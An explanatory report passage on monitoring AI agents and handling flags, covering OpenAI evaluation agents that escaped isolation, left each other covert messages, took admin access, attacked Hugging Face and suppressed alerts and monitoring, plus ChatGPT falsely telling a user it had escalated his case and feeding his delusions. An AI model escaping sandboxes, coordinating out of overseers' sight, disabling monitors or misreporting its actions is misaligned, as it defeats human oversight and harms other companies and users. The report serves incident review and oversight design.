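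Two models can easily share blind spots. Their developers may have trained them on much of the same text with similar methods, or trained one on the other's output. A newer version of a model is therefore a poor substitute for an independent reviewer.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of the mammography software used in MASAI. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. But for interval cancers the share hardly changed, at 44.5% and 45.0%. The upgrade therefore helped mainly with cancers that radiologists had already found, although the two versions may have given top scores to different interval cancers, and some interval cancers may not have been visible at screening.

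Two people can also miss the same thing. In Germany's screening program, two radiologists read each mammogram, yet the program found only about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. If their misses had been independent, each radiologist alone would have missed more than half of the cancers. It is more likely that many of them were invisible or very faint on the image, so a second look could not help much.

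The best second reviewer may be one that checks different evidence from the first. If a transcript omits a connection to an outside system, two models reading that transcript will both miss it, while a simple search of the network logs could find it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI likewise called for overlapping, independent controls.

A team can use planted cases to see how much its reviewers' misses overlap. If two reviewers each miss 10 of 100 cases and their errors are independent, there should be about one case that both miss. If both miss the same six cases, most of each reviewer's misses are shared.

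### Replaying monitors on past incidents

Companies also test monitors by running them on transcripts of real incidents. OpenAI reports that its current monitor would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also tested a separate model that reviews risky commands before an agent runs them, and found that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session tested.

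Anthropic ran several monitors on the three cybersecurity incidents it had studied in depth. The blocking monitors it built afterward reliably caught the behavior. A classifier from its coding product would have stopped two of the incidents but mostly missed the third. One of Anthropic's offline monitors, which check transcripts after the fact, would have missed one incident.

OpenAI's result is useful because it estimates how much warning people would have had. It does not show how many other pages the monitor would have sent in the same weeks, or whether anyone would have stopped the run. In June, staff had investigated an alert from the same type of evaluation and let the run continue. Anthropic's replay provides less information about warning time but more about the monitors' weaknesses, because it includes failures and compares several monitors on the same cases.

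Replays of old transcripts overstate how well a monitor works if it was built after the incident, because its designers already knew what to look for. OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight improved its ability to find this kind of behavior in old transcripts. Training a security model on data from after the test period creates the same problem. The monitor may have learned the details of one attack without getting better at recognizing new ones.

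The number of incidents is also small. If a monitor catches three out of three, it could still miss up to 63% of similar incidents, at 95% confidence. This bound assumes the three are a random sample, but they are the ones somebody managed to find.

A monitor can also flag the right transcript for the wrong reason. Anthropic's cyber classifiers flagged every incident transcript, but they also flag harmless hacking exercises. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) checked for this problem in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* They ran an AI on the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancer, and two radiologists checked whether it had marked the cancer's location. An AI team can similarly check which action triggered each flag.

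Finally, a transcript can't show what an agent would have done if a monitor had intervened. Anthropic partly addressed this by restarting models from the point where the coding classifier would have blocked them. In a limited number of these tests, Claude Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target after a block.

A fairer replay would use the monitor exactly as it stood before the incident. To test a new monitor, the team can build it using all but one of the known incidents, test it on the one left out, and repeat with a different incident left out each time. The team should also run the monitor on ordinary transcripts from the same weeks to see how many false pages would have arrived alongside the real one.

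## Deciding when a flag should stop an evaluation

A monitor's page prevents harm only if it reaches the right person in time and that person can stop the agents and decides to do so. In the weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, staff saw more than once that agents were doing things the test environment was supposed to prevent, but the evaluations continued. OpenAI has since changed its rules and now expects staff to pause a run after a severe flag unless they can show the flag is false.

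Most of what is public about these warnings comes from OpenAI. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior, but they covered only July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI set (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They did not examine how staff handled the warnings in May, June and early July.

### The warnings before the breach

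OpenAI meant to keep many of its agents off the internet and isolated from each other during training and testing. By late May, some had found ways around both limits and were leaving each other messages in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. An internal team saw an agent using this message board and others reaching the internet without permission. In its August reports, OpenAI did not identify the team or explain what the team thought the behavior meant or whom it told.

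This makes the May miss hard to place among the four ways of losing a real problem. If the team reported what it saw, someone misjudged the report or failed to act on it. If the team told nobody, then nobody raised a flag, even though people at the company had seen the problem.

On Saturday, June 27, a cybersecurity tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can exploit software flaws. They found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

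The monitor worked, and people read the alert and found out what the agents were doing, but they misjudged how much it mattered. They also seem to have missed that agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before, which responders discovered only on July 5.

OpenAI has not published the staff's reasoning. Tracing the activity to ExploitGym may have reassured them, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things. They may have treated a real problem as a benign trigger, as if the company had already accepted the behavior.

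Late on July 4, heavy agent activity made Artifactory unavailable, and OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert the next day. Responders found the administrator-level compromise, took the service offline the same day and revoked the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt Artifactory with tighter controls, which happened to erase the message board.

The leaders in charge responded quickly, but they treated the problem as a compromised service. They did not know about the message board, which other staff had seen in May and June, or understand why communication between agents was significant. So they misjudged the scope of the problem, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8, and they had a new message board that afternoon.

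OpenAI's timeline lists no alert during the breach itself, from July 11 to 13, so this miss belongs to the first kind, in which no monitor raises a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its chain-of-thought monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding, but not these evaluations. There was a lot of activity to detect, since about 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages and 700 of the agents joined the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

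Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

At 12:03 UTC on Sunday, July 19, the cybersecurity tool flagged unusual account activity involving Artifactory, the alert that led to the discovery. By then agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. OpenAI does not say when anyone first opened the alert, so it may have gone unread for part of that time. On July 20, the company found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realized that its own models were probably the attackers.

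### Whether overload played a part

Staff misjudged real warnings, but the record does not show that alarm fatigue was the reason. Responders read and investigated the June alert, and OpenAI does not say how many other alerts they were handling. An investigator would need to know how many similar alerts the on-call staff had received that month, and how many had been false alarms, before blaming overload.

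The programmer Willison (2026) suggests that the volume of tasks explains the lax monitoring, though it does not excuse it. A company training a model probably runs thousands of tasks in parallel and could easily miss a few agents leaving each other messages. This plausibly explains why nobody noticed the first messages in mid-May. It doesn't explain the later decisions, because a team had noticed by late May, and the June responders knew about the message board when they gave their advice.

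The alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all fell on weekends. If alerts were equally likely on every day of the week, all three would fall on weekends about 2% of the time. This is weak evidence of a staffing problem, because almost any three dates have some pattern that looks unlikely afterward. OpenAI draws no conclusion from the dates and has not published its weekend staffing. Responders did take the service offline on the day of the July 5 alert.

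A simpler explanation is that nobody connected the separate sightings. One team saw the message board in May and on-call staff saw it again in June, but the leaders who approved repairs in July had heard about neither. OpenAI acknowledges weaknesses in how it escalated early signs of misbehavior. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had also emailed executives to warn that testing was poorly monitored.

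### Judging the June decision in hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This hindsight bias makes the June decision hard to judge fairly. OpenAI's technical report concludes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its summary of the report, published the same day, says they "should have".

California sued OpenAI in November. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The state's lawyers wrote these allegations knowing about the breach. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replies that the lawsuit singles out the company over a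 challenge every major AI lab has identified.

A fair review would consider only what the responders could have known on June 27. They couldn't have known that agents would attack Hugging Face two weeks later, but they knew that agents in an isolated test were exchanging messages and using a shared service to move through the network. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for these tests and was relying on the isolation to keep them safe. Once the isolation had failed, there was little reason to let the run continue.

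The responders' advice would be easier to understand if they had investigated, say, 200 network scans that spring and all had been harmless. It would still be hard to defend, because this investigation had found more than a scan.

A company can reduce hindsight bias by asking people who don't know the outcome to judge the decision. It would give several engineers the case file as it stood when the staff decided, mixed with files from false alarms. If most of the engineers would have stopped the run, the staff probably made a mistake. If most would have continued, the company should change its rules, because other staff would have made the same choice. This would be hard with the Hugging Face case, which most engineers in the field would recognize, but it could work for less famous ones.

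It is also uncertain whether stopping the run in June would have prevented the breach. Stopping it would have given investigators time to find the administrator access, which was then only a day old. But the model that led the attack had trained while the message board existed, and OpenAI thinks training had reinforced this kind of unauthorized communication. If staff had stopped the run, fixed Artifactory and started again, they might have ended up in the same situation as on July 7, just a week earlier.

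### What a pause costs

The breach led to much longer pauses than the one staff had decided against in June. OpenAI temporarily stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company was delaying the release of its Astra model.

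Pausing one evaluation for a few days may do little harm, but a company that pauses for a real warning also has to pause for every false one that looks the same. The rule for setting review thresholds applies here too, with the harm from a needless pause in place of the effort wasted on a useless review.

Suppose a needless pause of an evaluation costs $50,000 in delays and staff time, and a justified one prevents $10 million of harm. Staff should then pause if the chance that the flag is real is more than about 0.5%, so even someone who is 99% sure that it is harmless should pause.

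Pausing a large training run can cost more. If it uses 10,000 chips that cost $3 an hour each, a six-hour pause wastes $180,000 unless the chips can do other work, and the break-even chance rises to about 1.8%. But letting the run continue may teach the model to repeat the behavior. OpenAI found cases in which its models had received rewards for using unintended methods.

A team can make pauses less disruptive by limiting what it stops. It might cut off the agents' network access, block new runs, or freeze a run so that it can resume later. Freezing a run also preserves evidence. In July, OpenAI needed until the next day to block all new ExploitGym runs, and it is now building tools to halt evaluations by task, type of agent or type of workload. Staff will probably hesitate less if they can stop one suspicious group of agents without shutting down everything.

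Companies can also pause before they have proof, as Anthropic did when it stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it began searching its old transcripts.

### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI described its revised incident response in August, when parts of it were still in development. The first part is a set of severity triggers, behaviors that staff must escalate, such as trying to get around a boundary, coordinating with other agents without authorization, or bypassing another company's security controls. In November, OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the company had created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals.

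With triggers like these, the person who notices the behavior does not have to predict what harm will follow. The team that saw the message board in May could have escalated it simply because agents were communicating without permission. However, OpenAI chose the examples after this incident, so they may not fit the next one as well.

The second part is paging. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect concerning activity, and it pages someone at any hour for the most severe alerts. The people paged can end the experiment, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

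Under these limits, up to an hour could pass between detection and a pause. At the pace of the Claude Mythos 5 run described earlier, an agent could take about 55 to 190 actions in an hour. OpenAI is therefore working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the page. For severe problems, it eventually aims to shut evaluations down without a human decision.

If the July 19 alert had paged someone immediately, the rule's 30 minutes would have run out at 12:33 UTC, more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets. But the rule would have applied only to severe alerts, and unusual account activity might not have counted as severe.

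The third part is decision rights, which specify who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify other companies or approve a restart. In June, the on-call staff "advised" that the run could continue, but OpenAI's report doesn't say who received the advice or had the final decision. When those roles are unclear, the adviser may expect someone else to decide while the person in charge thinks the adviser already has, and the run can continue without anyone having decided that it should.

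It makes sense to let any on-call responder pause a run without asking permission. The researchers running the evaluation may know best what is normal, but they also want their results. They should therefore be able to supply evidence but not veto the pause.

All of this depends on the alert reaching someone. According to Boone, the state notes in its lawsuit that OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If a monitor unexpectedly goes silent, the team should therefore treat the silence as a severe alert.

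### Who has to prove what

A severe flag now stops an evaluation unless someone has a good enough reason to continue. Previously, staff needed a good enough reason to stop. Both rules lead to the same result when the evidence is clear, but when it is unclear, the run now stops instead of continuing.

Staff will often be unsure after half an hour, because they can read only a small part of a transcript that covers 10 hours of work and may not be able to reach the person who designed the test. The old default let the agents keep working in such cases, while the new one gives the investigators more time.

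The new rule also needs a strict definition of "false". A flag should count as false only if the event did not happen or someone had authorized it, not because there is a harmless-sounding explanation. The June responders could explain the network activity as an attempt to pass a hacking test, but the activity was real and nobody had authorized the message board. Under this definition, they would have had to pause the run if the alert counted as severe. If "false" could also mean "nothing to worry about", they could have given the same advice under the new rule.

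A team can prepare for the 30 minutes by keeping a schedule of staged attacks, a list of what each evaluation permits and an up-to-date contact for each run. If the flagged activity matches the agents and time of an attack on the schedule, the responder can clear the page in a few minutes. Without these records, the responder has to either pause the evaluation or guess whether the activity is part of it.

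### How false pages could wear the rule down

Stopping work by default is easy to support when most pages are real. The invented figures below compare two levels of precision for a month in which a company receives four real severe pages. Staff clear three-quarters of the false pages within 30 minutes, and each remaining page, real or false, leads to a six-hour pause.

| | Half of pages are real | One page in 20 is real |
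|---|---|---|
| Severe pages | 8 | 80 |
| False pages | 4 | 76 |
| False pages cleared in time | 3 | 57 |
| Needless pauses | 1 | 19 |
| All pauses | 5 | 23 |
| Share of pauses that are justified | 80% | 17% |
| Hours paused | 30 | 138 |

Four pages a month for real incidents may be realistic for a large company. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If those cases were spread over a year, they would average almost seven a month, though the opening of the complaint does not give the period or the severity of each case.

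If all the pauses affect the same run, they take up about 4% of the month with the more precise monitor and about 19% with the less precise one. If a third of the pages arrive at night, the more precise monitor wakes someone about three times a month and the less precise one about 27 times.

In the second case, staff and managers would probably look for ways around the rule. Researchers might complain to whoever paused their run, and managers might narrow the definition of "severe" until the pages stopped. A tired responder could clear pages without checking them properly. Someone who marked every page as false would be right 95% of the time but would let all four real problems continue.

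Even careful responders may come to accept weaker evidence. Suppose "establish" means being 99% sure that a page is false. If half of all pages are real, then by Bayes' rule a responder needs evidence that is 99 times as likely with a false page as with a real one. If only one in 20 is real, evidence about five times as likely is enough. A reassuring line in the transcript might then seem sufficient, although agents can write such lines themselves.

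The rule should therefore require a specific kind of evidence before a responder clears a page, such as a matching entry in the schedule of staged attacks, and not just a level of confidence. The responder should record that evidence, and a second person should check a sample of the cleared pages. Planted cases can also test whether responders still pause when they should, as long as the test does not halt a real run for long.

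Better records can reduce pauses without the extra misses that a higher threshold might cause. If staff could correctly clear 95% of the false pages in time instead of 75%, the less precise monitor would cause about four needless pauses a month instead of 19. The monitor would still wake people just as often, so the team would also need to improve it.

A company could decide in advance that if, for example, fewer than a quarter of the pauses in a month were justified, the team must fix the monitor or the records within a set time. The pause rule would stay in force in the meantime. Without such a policy, the company is likely to relax the rule informally, one exception at a time.

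### Restarting after a pause

A pause helps only if the team learns enough before restarting the evaluation. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed its evaluations two days after the July 5 alert, but the agents found new flaws within about a day.

Before restarting the evaluation, the team should explain both the agents' behavior and the flaw that allowed it. If agents were communicating without permission, closing the channel they used doesn't explain why they did it, and they may try another. The team may need to change the task, use a different model or keep the agents off the network entirely.

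The team should also search for earlier flags about the same model, evaluation and shared services, and ask the people who wrote them what they saw. A search for Artifactory on July 6 would probably have led the team to the June investigation and the message board. The team would have found the May observation only if someone had written it down.

The first days after a restart deserve closer monitoring because they show whether the repair worked. The team could watch the runs live and page someone about any attempt to reach the internet, even a failed one. In July, two days of live monitoring would have covered both the renewed internet access and the new message board.

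Someone outside the team waiting for the results should approve restarting the evaluation. Each day of delay hurts that team, while the harm from restarting too soon may fall on another company.

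## Deciding what to do about a flagged user

Pausing an evaluation by mistake wastes a company's time and money, but overreacting to a flagged user can deprive that person of their account, privacy or freedom. Doing too little can lead to other people's deaths. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user in British Columbia after its systems flagged conversations about gun violence, but it did not tell the police. Eight months later, the user killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge.

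OpenAI's staff had read that flag and discussed what to do about it, so the warning was not overlooked. The argument since then has been about how strong the evidence must be before a company calls the police, and who should decide.

### Five responses, five thresholds

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles flags. When software flags a conversation, a trained reviewer reads it in context. The reviewer then dismisses the flag, acts on a broken rule or escalates the case. Investigators use structured criteria to assess the few cases that suggest serious harm. OpenAI bans people for breaking its rules, but it notifies the police only about "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

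A company has at least five possible responses, and mistakes with each one harm different people.

| Response | Harm if the user is harmless | Harm if the company wrongly holds back | Reasonable threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the user | Annoyance or insult | Someone drifting toward violence gets no early check | Low |
| Restrict some answers | A novelist or student loses useful information | The user gets practical help with an attack | Low, if easy to reverse |
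| Ban the account | The user loses their work and perhaps a source of support | The user keeps getting help | A clear breach of the rules, with a right to appeal |
| Contact a parent or friend | The user loses privacy, perhaps to someone who mistreats them | People who could step in know nothing | Signs of danger that this contact could reduce |
| Tell the police | A frightening visit, an arrest or worse | The intended victims have no protection | A credible threat of serious violence |

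A team can't decide on all five responses by using a single score and setting a higher threshold for each successive response, because the responses depend on different facts. A ban depends on whether the user broke the rules, while a police report depends on whether somebody is in danger. A frightened user who describes a brother's plan to shoot people has broken no rule, but the police may need to know. Someone who asks for bomb instructions to see whether ChatGPT will refuse has broken a rule but may be no danger to anyone. The cost rule for setting thresholds still applies, with different costs for each response.

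Software can handle the mildest responses, because mistakes with them do little harm. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and that the company might temporarily pause an account after several chats end this way. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't say how many chats it had ended or how many accounts it had paused or banned. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell how often the milder measures affect harmless users.

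Contacting a family member carries its own risk, because that person may be the intended victim. In Tumbler Ridge, the first people to die were the shooter's mother and half-brother.

### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

The banned account belonged to Jesse Van Rootselaar. According to a lawsuit described by IBTimes UK, she had sent ChatGPT messages about gun violence over several consecutive days. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed two members of her family at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

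McIntyre (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* that victims' families, survivors, the provincial government and the school district had brought 41 lawsuits by November. The two sides agree on the outline of events but not on how OpenAI reached its decision.

| Status | What the parties say |
|---|---|
| Admitted | OpenAI banned the account in June 2025. It considered telling the police and decided against it. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting |
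| Alleged | OpenAI's reviewers judged the threat credible and recommended telling Canadian police. The team responsible for public relations, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them, and chief executive Sam Altman approved the decision |
| Disputed | OpenAI denies that Lehane took part or that public relations influenced the decision. It says the case fell short of its threshold for a referral |

The Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had considered alerting the police. Altman later wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not done so. His apology does not establish that the reviewers recommended a referral or that anyone overruled them.

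The allegation about Lehane comes from complaints filed in September. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, quotes a complaint that makes the allegation "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they think are true but cannot yet prove firsthand. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the investigators and the legal department report to Kwon and that Lehane had no part in the original decision. In the reply Bond quotes, Kwon disputes who made the decision and why, but does not address whether the reviewers recommended calling the police.

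The plaintiffs' accounts also differ on how many people wanted to tell the police. McIntyre describes a claim that two employees recommended it, while the lawsuit reported in IBTimes UK puts the number at about 12. If two of 12 reviewers recommended it, OpenAI may have resolved a real disagreement among its experts, but if all 12 did, someone rejected a unanimous recommendation.

The chat logs may soon be public. On December 3, a federal judge ordered their release on December 8, except for the conversations about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The logs could show what information the reviewers had, but not who made the decision. Readers will also need to check which of the two accounts each conversation came from. The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition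 device Van Rootselaar had 3D-printed and suggested improvements. If that exchange took place on the second account, nobody could have considered it in June 2025.

### A credible threat that is not imminent

At the time, OpenAI's policy required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by Edelson PC, the law firm that represents many of the plaintiffs. The attack came eight months after the flag, so even a reviewer who knew in June that it would happen in February might have judged the threat credible but not imminent. In that case the rule was at fault, and more reviewers or shorter queues would not have changed the result.

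OpenAI's April 2026 policy is more flexible. The company can now find a risk even if the user hasn't stated the target, means and timing, which makes sense because few people planning an attack will describe all three to a chatbot. However, the risk still has to be imminent and credible.

A credible threat with no date needs a response somewhere between a ban and an emergency call. The company could ask a police threat-assessment unit for advice, search regularly for new accounts belonging to the same person, and set a date to review the case. The search matters because the company can't monitor a banned user without finding their new account. If OpenAI had linked Van Rootselaar's second account to the first, its staff would have had another chance to assess the danger.

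The judge's ruling describes a user who identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health problems. A parent, perhaps the obvious person to contact in such a case, may be hard to reach. OpenAI did not introduce parental controls until the fall of 2025, and they work only if the parent and teenager have linked their accounts.

It's also unclear whether a call to the police in June would have prevented the shooting. That depends on what officers would have found and what they could lawfully have done about it.

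The courts may decide whether OpenAI was legally required to make the call. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that because ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, OpenAI shared the duty California places on psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. A win for OpenAI on these points would settle its liability, but its threshold could still have been too high.

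### Allan Brooks and the tools that may not have been running

In May 2025, a month before OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar, ChatGPT was persuading another user, Allan Brooks, that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. This went on for nearly a month. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, later analyzed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), he reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

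That finding shows OpenAI had a way to detect the problem, but not that anyone ignored a flag. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*, a news report on Adler's analysis, notes it is unclear whether OpenAI was running such tools on ChatGPT conversations at the time. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* suggests it was not. The company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and had not yet begun to search for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Most likely, then, no monitor flagged Brooks.

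Brooks raised an alarm himself. When he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know what had happened, it replied that it had marked the conversation for human review as a high-severity incident. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't do this. Brooks then wrote to the company's support team about severe psychological harm, and the reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. Two further attempts also failed to reach anyone who could act.

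OpenAI received a clear warning and misjudged it. Adler acknowledges that the support team handles an enormous number of questions and that many of its staff are not equipped to help people in crisis. Either the volume or a lack of training could explain the poor replies, and Adler's account doesn't show how much each contributed.

None of the harsher responses in the table would have suited this case. Brooks was not threatening anyone, and the tools flagged the chatbot's behavior, not his. He needed the software to stop encouraging him and a person to read his report. OpenAI's researchers had already considered prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, according to MIT Media Lab's copy of the same investigation. Some colleagues thought the study behind the idea was too small and poorly designed, and the company didn't adopt the idea until months later.

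### The people who read the conversations

The Pulitzer Center's republished investigation, *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, describes a tiny team that has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing content. One member, Sarah, used to feel as if she read people's diaries for a living.

Even at 10 seconds each, reading a million messages would take one person about 2,800 hours, or more than two years at 30 hours a week and 44 weeks a year. A small team therefore depends on software to choose what it reads, and may read a conversation only after the harm has happened.

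This is some of the most direct evidence of overload at an AI company, but it doesn't explain any particular miss. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* confirms that a "small team" reviews conversations in which users seem to be planning to hurt others and can ban accounts. The company's April 2026 account of the process doesn't give the team's size or the number of flags.

The work is also hard on the people who do it. Kwon told Bond that they may face a decision on any working day that they never stop thinking about. Distress could affect their judgment. Someone who reads violent fantasies all day may stop finding them alarming, while someone who has just learned that a banned user killed people may refer every similar case for months.

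A company can limit how many hours anyone spends reading threats and require a second person for every police referral. It should also limit how many invented threats it plants to measure detection, since each one adds to what reviewers have to read.

### From dozens of referrals to hundreds

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Earlier reporting put the number at 15 to 30 a year. If the new pace continues, the company will make more than 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times the earlier figure.

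The two figures may not count the same things. Rijo notes that OpenAI gave no figure for an earlier quarter and no breakdown by country, agency, type of threat or result. The rise could reflect a lower threshold, better detection, more users or more threats. (Images of child sexual abuse follow a separate route, through reports to child-protection hotlines.)

OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to news stories about a cyberstalking case in Florida and a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. In the Brazilian case, OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and left on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

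If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. But the man's lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could show whether the chatbot encouraged him or whether both sides were treating the exchange as fiction. The dates imply that police arrested him around June 20, so the referral was not one of the 200 made in the third quarter.

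To judge the increase, outsiders first need to know how many referrals concerned real threats. Even if the share of real threats fell, the change might not have been a mistake. Suppose that OpenAI used to make seven referrals a quarter, four of them about real threats, and now makes 200, of which 30 are real. The share falls from 57% to 15%, but the police hear of 26 more real threats each quarter. They also receive the names of 167 more harmless people, or about six for each additional real threat.

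"Real" is hard to define here. If officers visit someone and no attack follows, they may have prevented one, or there may never have been a plan. An arrest doesn't settle the question either, as the Brazilian case shows. OpenAI could reduce the guesswork by publishing how many referrals led to no further action, a welfare check, an arrest, a charge or a conviction.

The second unknown is whether the police can cope. At 20 hours per case, 200 referrals would occupy about eight full-time officers for the quarter. That is a small load across many countries, but two referrals in a week are a lot for a small-town force. The police also have to triage each referral, so a company that sends mostly harmless cases passes its false-alarm problem on to them.

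Outsiders also need to know what happened to the people wrongly referred, including how many faced a search, lost a job or spent time in custody. A company won't learn this unless it asks the police for outcomes and gives those people a way to complain. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to publishing any of these figures.

Even complete referral figures would leave out the cases OpenAI reviewed and decided not to refer. The Tumbler Ridge decision became known only because of the shooting.

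### The privacy case against wider reporting

People tell chatbots about anger and violent thoughts that they would never act on, and some do so because they have nobody else to tell. If they expect a police visit, they may stop, and the chatbot would then have no chance to calm them or direct them to help. OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that frequent referrals could distress young people when officers arrive unannounced. The concern is reasonable, though the company had an interest in raising it after the shooting.

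A police visit can also be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. Adler mentions a distressed ChatGPT user who died in a confrontation with police in April 2025, but does not link the death to a referral.

Lowering the threshold also has diminishing returns. Suppose reviewers escalate 2,000 cases, of which 20 involve a real plan. With a strict rule, the company reports 18 of the 20, along with 5% of the harmless users, or 99 people. With a looser rule, it reports one more real plan but also 20% of the harmless users, or 396 people. Some would accept 297 more needless police contacts to stop one mass shooting, but the choice is harder if the police could not have stopped it anyway.

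It is unclear how well the law protects users. In the court dispute over the chat logs, OpenAI failed to show that the U.S. Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT. The ruling concerned disclosure for a court case, not tips to the police, but it leaves users more dependent on each company's own rules.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, argues that companies should be legally required to report violent threats instead of regulating themselves. A legal duty would stop a company from staying silent to protect its image. It could also lead companies to report everything, since they would be penalized for missing a threat but probably not for causing a needless police visit. A law that also required reporting on the outcomes of referrals and penalized careless ones would reduce the incentive to over-report.

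The privacy argument is strongest against automatic reporting and against referrals based on a single violent remark. It is much weaker when trained reviewers have read the whole conversation and believe that particular people are in danger.

### What to write down

A written record makes it possible to check a decision later without relying on anyone's memory. The example below is invented.

| Field | What to record | Example |
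|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Whether the user describes a plan, a wish or a story | A plan in several stages, repeated on three days, with no sign of fiction |
| Target | Who or where, even if unnamed | A former employer's warehouse |
| Means | What the user has or is trying to get | Claims to own a rifle; nobody has verified this |
| Imminence | Any date, deadline or preparation | No date, but mentions a staff party in five weeks |
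| Evidence read | Which messages, from both sides | All 140 messages from the past month |
| Recommendations | What each reviewer advised, and why | One advised a ban only; two advised a ban and a police referral |
| Decision | Who made it, when, and the reason for each response | The head of investigations chose a ban and a referral, because the target and means were specific |
| Next check | When someone will look again, and for what | In two weeks, for new accounts and a reply from the police |

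The reviewers should fill in the first four fields before they discuss what to do, so that a preferred outcome doesn't shape how they describe the threat. A blank field should not rule out a referral. The target and the rifle would still be good reasons to act if the user in the example had never mentioned the party.

Anyone who overrules a recommendation to call the police should have to sign the record and give a reason. People responsible for public relations should have no vote. According to Kwon, they had none at OpenAI, but a signed record from June 2025 would be much better evidence than a statement made after the lawsuits.

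The record is sensitive because it collects the most worrying things a person has written. The company should restrict who can open it and delete it after a fixed period if nothing further happens. That period should be longer than a few months, because the next warning may come much later and from a new account.

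## Handling incident reports from staff, users and outsiders

A company that refers threats to the police adds to their queue, and it also has to manage its own queue of reports from employees, customers and outside researchers. A monitor keeps raising flags even when people ignore them, but a person who gets no answer may stop reporting. *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting* (Evans, Berry and colleagues, 2006) surveyed doctors and nurses in South Australia and found that lack of feedback was the most common barrier to reporting, cited by 58% of the doctors and 62% of the nurses. The survey recorded what staff said, so it doesn't prove that more feedback would have produced more reports.

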